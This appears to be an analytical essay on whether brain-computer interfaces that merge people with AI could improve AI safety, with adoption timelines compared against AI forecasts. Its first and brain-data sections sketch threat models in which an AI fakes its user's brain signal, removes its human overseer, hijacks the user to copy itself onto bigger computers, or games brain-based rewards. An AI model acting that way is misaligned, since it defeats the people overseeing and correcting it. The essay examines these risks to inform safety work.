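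### Whether merging would make AI safer

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, collects arguments on both sides and cites a useful division of the roles that BCIs might play in AI safety. They might enhance people, merge them with AI, or supply data for alignment. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, is most sceptical about merging.

One complaint is that nobody has explained what merging involves. niplav searched for a public account of how it would make AI safe, found none that was satisfactory, and thought it worrying that Musk had built a company on the idea. It is possible to fill in the details, though, and niplav sketches several versions:

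- An AI proposes outcomes, the user's brain activity shows how desirable each one is, and the AI pursues the best.
- The user follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and stops it when it goes wrong.
- People with implants do the long-term planning, where bad goals are most dangerous, and AI does the short-term tasks.
- The user can override the AI's decisions at any moment.

Engineers could build and test crude forms of these, so the idea has some substance. But in each version a person supervises or works alongside a separate AI. None makes the AI part of the person in Urban's sense, so none supports the third premise.

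niplav also argues that a merger may be no more than faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its workings or stop it. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, illustrates the point. Vance, in *The Merge*, calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg", but he uses his implant to move a cursor, browse the web and play games, as other people do by hand. The best reply is that enough speed can change what is possible. A supervisor who could follow an AI's reasoning in real time might catch a deception that someone reading the transcript the next day would miss. This would require people to take in information much faster than they do now, and a faster link does not make the brain understand faster.

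An AI with the wrong goals would also have a reason to get rid of its human part, because a person who can override it is an obstacle to those goals, whatever they are. niplav assumes an AI that single-mindedly maximises some goal, and real systems may not behave that way. If designers made the AI unable to act without a signal from its user's brain, it might learn to fake the signal or persuade the user to give it, so the designers would again face the problem of controlling something cleverer than themselves. An AI that already shared its user's goals would not need this safeguard. Merging could help most with an AI between these two cases, whose goals are roughly right and which accepts correction.

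Writing to the brain creates a further danger, because people have long experience of resisting lies and flattery but none of resisting signals sent straight to their neurons. niplav warns that an AI with this access could take control of its user and have them copy it onto more powerful computers. A read-only interface would prevent such a takeover, and present-day stimulation can do little more than produce touch sensations and spots of light. However, Urban's AI layer would have to put its answers into the user's mind, so a read-only device would give up much of what was supposed to make it a merger. Even with a read-only device, an AI that understood its user well enough could mislead them through a screen, for example by arranging its own inner workings to look as if it were suffering.

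Finally, capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful, could buy the same implants as safety researchers. If both groups work twice as fast, dangerous AI arrives sooner and safety research is no further ahead. niplav's best case for an exception is a safety-minded company that gains a long lead in BCIs and supplies them only to alignment researchers. Merge Labs does not fit that description, since OpenAI, which builds some of the most powerful AI, is an investor and research partner.

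### How much a faster interface speeds up work

Suppose a researcher works with an AI in ten-minute cycles. She spends one minute entering commands and nine minutes reading, thinking and waiting for results. An interface that made entering commands instant would cut the cycle to nine minutes, so improving the interface alone could make her work at most 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.11, times as fast.

In general, if entering commands takes a share p of the cycle and the new interface is k times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by:

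1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

| Share of time spent entering commands | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

niplav points out that any such gain is a constant factor. If implants make supervisors twice as effective and the AI then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. For an AI whose speed doubled every year, a gain of 1.11 would last about eight weeks.

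An interface might save more time if it also spared users from working out what to ask for. Naomi Bashkansky worked on OpenAI's alignment team before leaving in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery, according to 凤凰网's *00后天才少女官宣，已离开openAI加入脑机接口创企* (2026). In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a morning in 2027 when she looks at a chart and is confused by its labels. Her headband detects this, and software tells an AI agent to relabel the chart. If skipping the step of working out what to ask for saved two more minutes of the ten-minute cycle, the maximum speedup would rise from 1.11 to 1.43 times.

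By 2030, she expects AI companies to train their models to take in encoded brain activity directly. By 2035, she expects an AI that feels like "a sixth sense and another limb" and is no longer "other", the word Musk used in 2017. All three forecasts are unresolved. She works for the company that would have to make them come true, and she calls them "optimistic but highly plausible".

Bashkansky reports that in Conduit's early results, the decoder's output gets closer in meaning to what people wrote as the company collects more data, with each tenfold increase in hours recorded adding about the same improvement. She gives no accuracy figure, so it is unclear how many tenfold increases the 2027 headband would need.

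The same arithmetic limits a merged team. If the human part of a job takes 10% of the time and AI does the rest, even an infinitely fast AI can make the team at most ten times as fast. An AI working alone has no such limit, which is why niplav expects AI-only systems to outcompete mixed ones once AI is better than people at most of the work. The best reply is that the human decides what the work is for, and speed doesn't help if the AI is working towards the wrong goal. Companies under pressure might still remove the human unless governments required one in the loop. If governments could enforce that rule worldwide, they could also enforce it for people using keyboards, without brain-computer interfaces.

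### Brain data for teaching AI human values

A more modest proposal is to train AI on brain recordings without merging people with AI. Developers now teach AI systems what people want mostly through text and ratings of answers, which capture only a small part of what people think and feel. A recording made while someone reads an answer might show that they found it funny, slightly dishonest and not worth the effort, all of which a single rating would hide.

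In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists spent two hours considering how neurotechnology might help with AI alignment. The *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes two ways to use brain recordings. Researchers could label a large collection of recordings with the values or traits people were expressing, then train a model to recognise them. They could also use the brain's responses as a reward, so that an AI learns to prefer actions that people react to well.

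Most of niplav's objections to merging don't apply here. The interface only has to read signals, the person doesn't have to keep pace with the AI, and volunteers could provide the data long before anyone used the finished system. A commenter on the workshop report suggested that a simple EEG cap, or even a watch that measures changes in the skin, might detect disgust or fear well enough to be useful. They proposed comparing these signals with feedback from another AI, which many developers already use in training.

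Researchers could now train one model on people's ratings and another on the same ratings plus EEG, then see which better predicts what new volunteers endorse after thinking a question over. If EEG did not improve the predictions, better sensors might still help, but the case for spending alignment money on them would be weaker. niplav already suspects that the money would do more good in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems.

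The harder problem is that people's reactions can differ from their values. Someone can feel disgust at an operation they are glad to have, or pleasure at flattery they would rather not receive. niplav doubts that the brain stores its ultimate goals in a form separable from its habits and plans. An AI rewarded based on brain responses might also learn to trigger those responses instead of producing the outcomes people want, and it would learn how from the recordings.

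The workshop's participants sorted their ideas into six groups, which also included enhancing people, copying whole brains into software and interleaving human and AI thought. They ranked the groups by likely benefit, feasibility and speed. The approaches they ranked as most beneficial tended to be the least feasible and the slowest. But they thought interleaving human and AI thought, the closest of the six to Musk's merger, would be slow and difficult and might not help alignment much even if it succeeded. The rankings were quick judgements by a few people, who had chosen which factor to rank. Nobody chose cost, so the organisers ranked it themselves.

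### Enhanced researchers and a pause in AI

BCIs might instead make people clever enough to solve alignment or to do without superhuman AI. The forum post *Biological superintelligence* argues that enhanced people, or software copies of human brains, would avoid the alignment problem altogether because their minds would work like human ones. It adds that they must arrive before AI matches people at most intellectual work. A commenter replied that neither brain copies nor good enough implants were likely to arrive in time.

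niplav lists what an implant might offer: instant access to facts, a more reliable memory, room to hold about 11 items in mind instead of 7, and a way to send someone a complicated idea without explaining it. No implant has done any of these for a healthy person. In the experiments with memory implants, people whose memory was already intact gained little.

A human mind does not guarantee good judgement. niplav notes that the people building potentially dangerous AI are already very intelligent, so making them more intelligent might not make them more careful. Greater intelligence might help them weigh the arguments about risk, but it could also leave a small group of enhanced people "drunk with power".

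A pause in AI development would make this route more promising. If governments or companies stopped training more powerful systems, enhanced safety researchers could keep working while capabilities researchers could not train the systems they designed. This answers the objection that both groups would gain equally from enhancement. The workshop's participants considered slowing AI down to give neurotechnology time to develop, but thought it would be difficult because it conflicts with people's financial and personal interests.

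The pause would have to last as long as the enhancement took. Capabilities researchers who had been enhanced could still discover cheaper ways to train AI, which would make the pause easier to break. The enhancement would also have to be large. Choosing among ten embryos might add three or four IQ points. A pause long enough for those children to become scientists would also give universities time to train thousands of extra researchers without enhancing anyone. The case for enhancement is strongest if alignment is so hard that no number of ordinary researchers could solve it.

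### Interfaces under a totalitarian state

Musk wants people to merge with AI partly so that no dictator can monopolise it. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that he later described Neuralink's long-term aim as a "democratization of intelligence", to keep it out of the sole control of governments and large corporations. But *A New X-Risk Factor*, a 2020 essay cited by niplav, argues that brain-computer interfaces make it more likely that a totalitarian state could hold power permanently.

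Past dictatorships fell partly because people could hide what they thought until enough of them were ready to act. A state that could read brains might find dissenters before they spoke to one another, and if it could also write to brains, it might prevent dissent entirely. Urban worried about a similar threat on a smaller scale, that a hacker could change how people vote without their noticing. He expected a large brain-security industry to emerge in response, but in a totalitarian state the government would control that industry too.

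Read-only interfaces protect people from manipulation by an AI but offer little protection from surveillance, which only requires reading. People are protected now because decoders require their cooperation. Casey Harrell's decoder works because he spends hours training it and then tries to speak. Conduit hopes to decode thoughts that people have not deliberately put into words, and if it succeeds, staying silent will no longer be enough to keep those thoughts private.

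Widespread ownership of implants would not prevent abuse if a few companies ran the software, since a government would only need to take over those companies. Designs that process brain signals on the user's own device and let the user switch the device off would make this harder. These designs would have to be in place before such a government came to power, because it would have no reason to allow them afterwards.

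## Whether an interface could arrive in time to matter for AI safety

Even if the objections to merging are wrong and a good enough interface would make AI safer, the interface would still have to arrive before AI became too powerful to control.

### Five steps and how long they take

A company that wanted to merge healthy people with AI would need approval for one group of patients, approval for healthy users, an interface faster than typing or speaking, a way to write complex information into the brain, and enough users to matter. For each step, the table gives an optimistic duration and a base rate, which is how long the closest comparable work has taken.

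| Step | Optimistic | Source of the estimate | Base rate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for one group of patients | 3 years | Neuralink's own target | 11 years | The 14-year median, counted from Neuralink's first patient |
| Approval for healthy users | 5 years | Gap between two approvals for deep brain stimulation | 14 years | The same median, as if for a new device |
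| Faster than keyboard and voice | 4 years | Casey Harrell's gains in speed | 20 years | Gains in typing speed since 2021 |
| Writing complex information | 11 years | Argus retinal implant, first patient to approval | 30 years | The Illinois visual implant |
| A million users | 15 years | Yearly doubling from 30 | 50 years | Growth of cochlear implants |
| Total, one step after another | 38 years (2064) | | 125 years (2151) | |

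Harrell's speed rose from 32 to 56 words per minute in about two years. If it kept growing by the same percentage, it would reach 170, the top of the range for ordinary speech, in another four years. Typing speed with implants has risen only 22% in five years, and at that rate of growth it would take about twenty more years to reach 50 words per minute.

Even the base rates may underestimate the time needed. No regulator has approved a brain implant for healthy people, so the 14 years is only a proxy. The two visual implants produce crude images, which are much simpler than ideas or knowledge. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists its vision trial as "upcoming", after a preclinical implant in a blind cat.

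Companies can work on several steps at once, which shortens the total time. Approval for healthy users has to come after the new interface, because a trial must show that the device improves something. On the optimistic figures, the research takes 11 years and the approval 5, so approval comes in 2042. Meanwhile, the numbers of surgeons, factories and patients with implants keep growing. If every new recipient after approval is healthy, a million healthy people have the interface in 2043. The same calculation with the base rates gives 2077.

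The 2043 date requires the writing method, approval and adoption all to go well. If each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all three would be 12.5%, and 50% is generous for the writing method.

### From 30 recipients to a million

Neuralink has implanted its device in just over 30 people. If that number doubled every year, it would reach about a million at the end of 2041 and a billion ten years later. Musk's argument that no person or machine could overpower the rest depends on a billion people having the device.

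Starting from the about 200 people worldwide who have any implanted BCI would bring the date forward by less than three years. Neuralink's growth in 2026 has also been slower than yearly doubling. It went from 21 participants in January to between 31 and 35 in November, which is a doubling every 14 to 18 months. At that pace, it would reach a million people between about 2044 and 2049. If it met its target of 20,000 surgeries a year in 2031 and then doubled that number every year, it would reach a million in 2036.

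Patients alone could support part of this growth. *Superintelligence Superintimate* puts the number of people with ALS at about 300,000 worldwide. Yearly doubling would exceed that number in 14 years. The paper also counts roughly 3.5 million Americans who need communication aids because of movement or speech disorders.

Cochlear implants spread far more slowly, although they work well and insurers often pay for them. The number of recipients grew from one in 1961 to 200,000 in the United States in 2019, doubling every 3.3 years on average.

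If the aim is to help alignment researchers rather than protect everyone, a thousand users might be enough instead of a million. Going from 30 users to a thousand takes only five doublings, so adoption then hardly affects the schedule. The dates become 2042 on the optimistic figures and 2070 on the base rates.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve for each AI model that relates a task's length to the model's chance of completing it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

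*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, models will complete tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) by autumn 2028. That is more than a year before Neuralink's target date for approval in its first group of patients.

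The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because over the 17 years of the optimistic schedule it would reach tasks that take a person longer than the age of the universe. Even in the short run, a doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

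Estimates for the longest tasks are also uncertain. Early in 2026, METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) points out that nobody knows how long a horizon a model would need to replace human programmers, or whether any horizon would be enough.

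Another limitation is that developers can train AI more easily on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's newer tests include work that requires judgement, and the results were weaker. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

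The writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest case against extrapolating the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, projected from benchmark scores, with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The central estimates from real work are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the projection is 133 and 177 times as long. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not published similar data. It suggests that reliable, unsupervised AI is further away than the chart implies, but not that progress has stopped.

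Other measures point to faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed how well OpenAI's pretrained models, before any further training, predict unseen text from the company's own code. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

AI is also helping to build its successors. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

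### When forecasters expect more advanced AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

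Most other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI Timelines* gives the Metaculus estimate.

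| Forecast | Made | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AGI, undefined (*State of AI Report*) | October 2026 | 2027 |
| AGI (Metaculus) | February 2026 | Median 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027 |
| AGI (LEAP panel) | April–May 2026 | Median 2050 |

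The optimistic date for a million merged users is 12 years after the Metaculus median and only seven years before the LEAP median. The base-rate date is later than every forecast in the table.

Past errors in AI forecasts make implants look less likely to arrive in time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that experts, skilled forecasters and the public had mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, which gives a delay ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait) of about 0.06.

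AI forecasts can also be too early. Todd found that when company leaders expected something within six months, it typically took six to 18. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed 2025 scenario, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and later at about 75%. These errors are still smaller than most of Musk's in forecasting Neuralink's first implant.

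Superhuman AI researchers might not lead to superintelligence immediately. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress from there to superintelligence. That might leave a few more years for other safety measures, but an implant would take longer than that.

### Whether AI could speed up neurotechnology

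AI could shorten some of the steps considerably. *Superintelligence Superintimate* suggests that decoders trained on many people's recordings could cut each new user's calibration from hours to minutes, and that implants could run these decoders on the device by 2035. Software already adjusts deep brain stimulation in response to a patient's brain activity, and better AI might find stimulation patterns that convey more than a touch or a spot of light. AI could also design electrodes, analyse trials and draft applications.

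There is less to gain from using AI in surgery, healing and follow-up. AI might predict some side effects earlier, but regulators would want evidence from people before trusting those predictions.

Suppose AI makes design, decoding, analysis and paperwork ten times as fast but does not speed up surgery or follow-up. NeuroPace took eight years to get from the start of its main trial to approval, and about half of that time went on analysis, the application and review, so assume that half of each approval step speeds up. For the faster interface and the writing method, assume that two-thirds of the work speeds up.

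| Healthy users needed | Optimistic | Optimistic, with AI's help | Base rate | Base rate, with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 2043 | 2041 | 2077 | 2076 |
| A thousand | 2042 | 2034 | 2070 | 2048 |

If AI speeds up research, interfaces would reach a million users at most two years sooner, because adoption would then be the limiting factor. They would reach a thousand users eight years sooner on the optimistic figures and 22 years sooner on the base rates. AI therefore helps the plan to enhance researchers far more than the plan for everyone to merge with AI. Robots that could do the whole operation would speed up adoption too, but people would still have to want the surgery.

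A much more powerful AI might remove these limits, for instance by inventing an interface that needs no surgery and proving that the interface is safe. But Musk wants people to merge with AI before such a powerful one exists. If people could already trust that AI to redesign their brains, they would have found some other way to make it safe.

### Interfaces without surgery

Wearable devices could spread much faster than implants. NeuroSky had sold about a million EEG headsets by the early 2010s, when only a few dozen people had implanted BCIs. If a headset could write complex information to the brain and regulators treated it as a consumer product, the optimistic date for a million users would move up to about 2039. It would not be earlier because the writing method would still take 11 years to develop.

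No existing headset comes close to merging people with AI in Musk's sense, and even Merge Labs' first ultrasound device might require surgery. A read-only headset could reach a million people by 2030 without achieving that kind of merger.

### A pause or agreed limits on AI

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

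A pause that began just before the Metaculus median of 2031 would have to last about 12 years on the optimistic figures, or 46 on the base rates, to leave time for a million merged users. If it had to begin in 2027, it would have to last 16 or 50 years. In the best case, a pause from 2031 would need to last only three years to leave time for a thousand enhanced researchers, but that case assumes that AI makes much of the research ten times as fast. A pause that froze AI at its present level might not allow that speedup. Limits on general-purpose systems that still let scientists build specialised tools for neuroscience would preserve more of it.

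### Verdicts for 2030, 2040 and 2060

Merging people with AI through brain-computer interfaces will almost certainly not make AI safer by 2030. On Neuralink's own schedule, its implants would be approved only for patients by then, and nobody can yet write complex information into a brain. A pause in AI development would not change this, because the technology would still be missing. For merging to help by 2030, researchers would need to find a working method of writing to the brain in the next year or two, and regulators would have to let healthy people use it after very little follow-up.

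A million merged users by 2040 is also very unlikely, since even the optimistic schedule puts this later. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that a thousand researchers will have a useful implant by then. They are even less likely to have it before AI becomes hard to control, unless AGI arrives well after the Metaculus median. A pause lasting through most of the 2030s would improve the odds if AI kept speeding up neuroscience. If nobody has shown a way to write complex information into a human brain by the early 2030s, the chance will be close to zero.

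There is perhaps a one-in-four chance of a million users by 2060, because that year falls between the optimistic date and the base-rate one. Whether the interface would help depends mostly on how quickly AI develops. If LEAP's median forecast is right, it might arrive in time, but on any of the earlier forecasts, AI would already have had decades to become dangerous, and only a pause lasting a generation would leave time for merging. The odds would fall sharply if Zheng and Meister's limit of about ten bits per second applies however people connect to a computer, because more years of engineering would not provide the bandwidth that Musk's argument requires.
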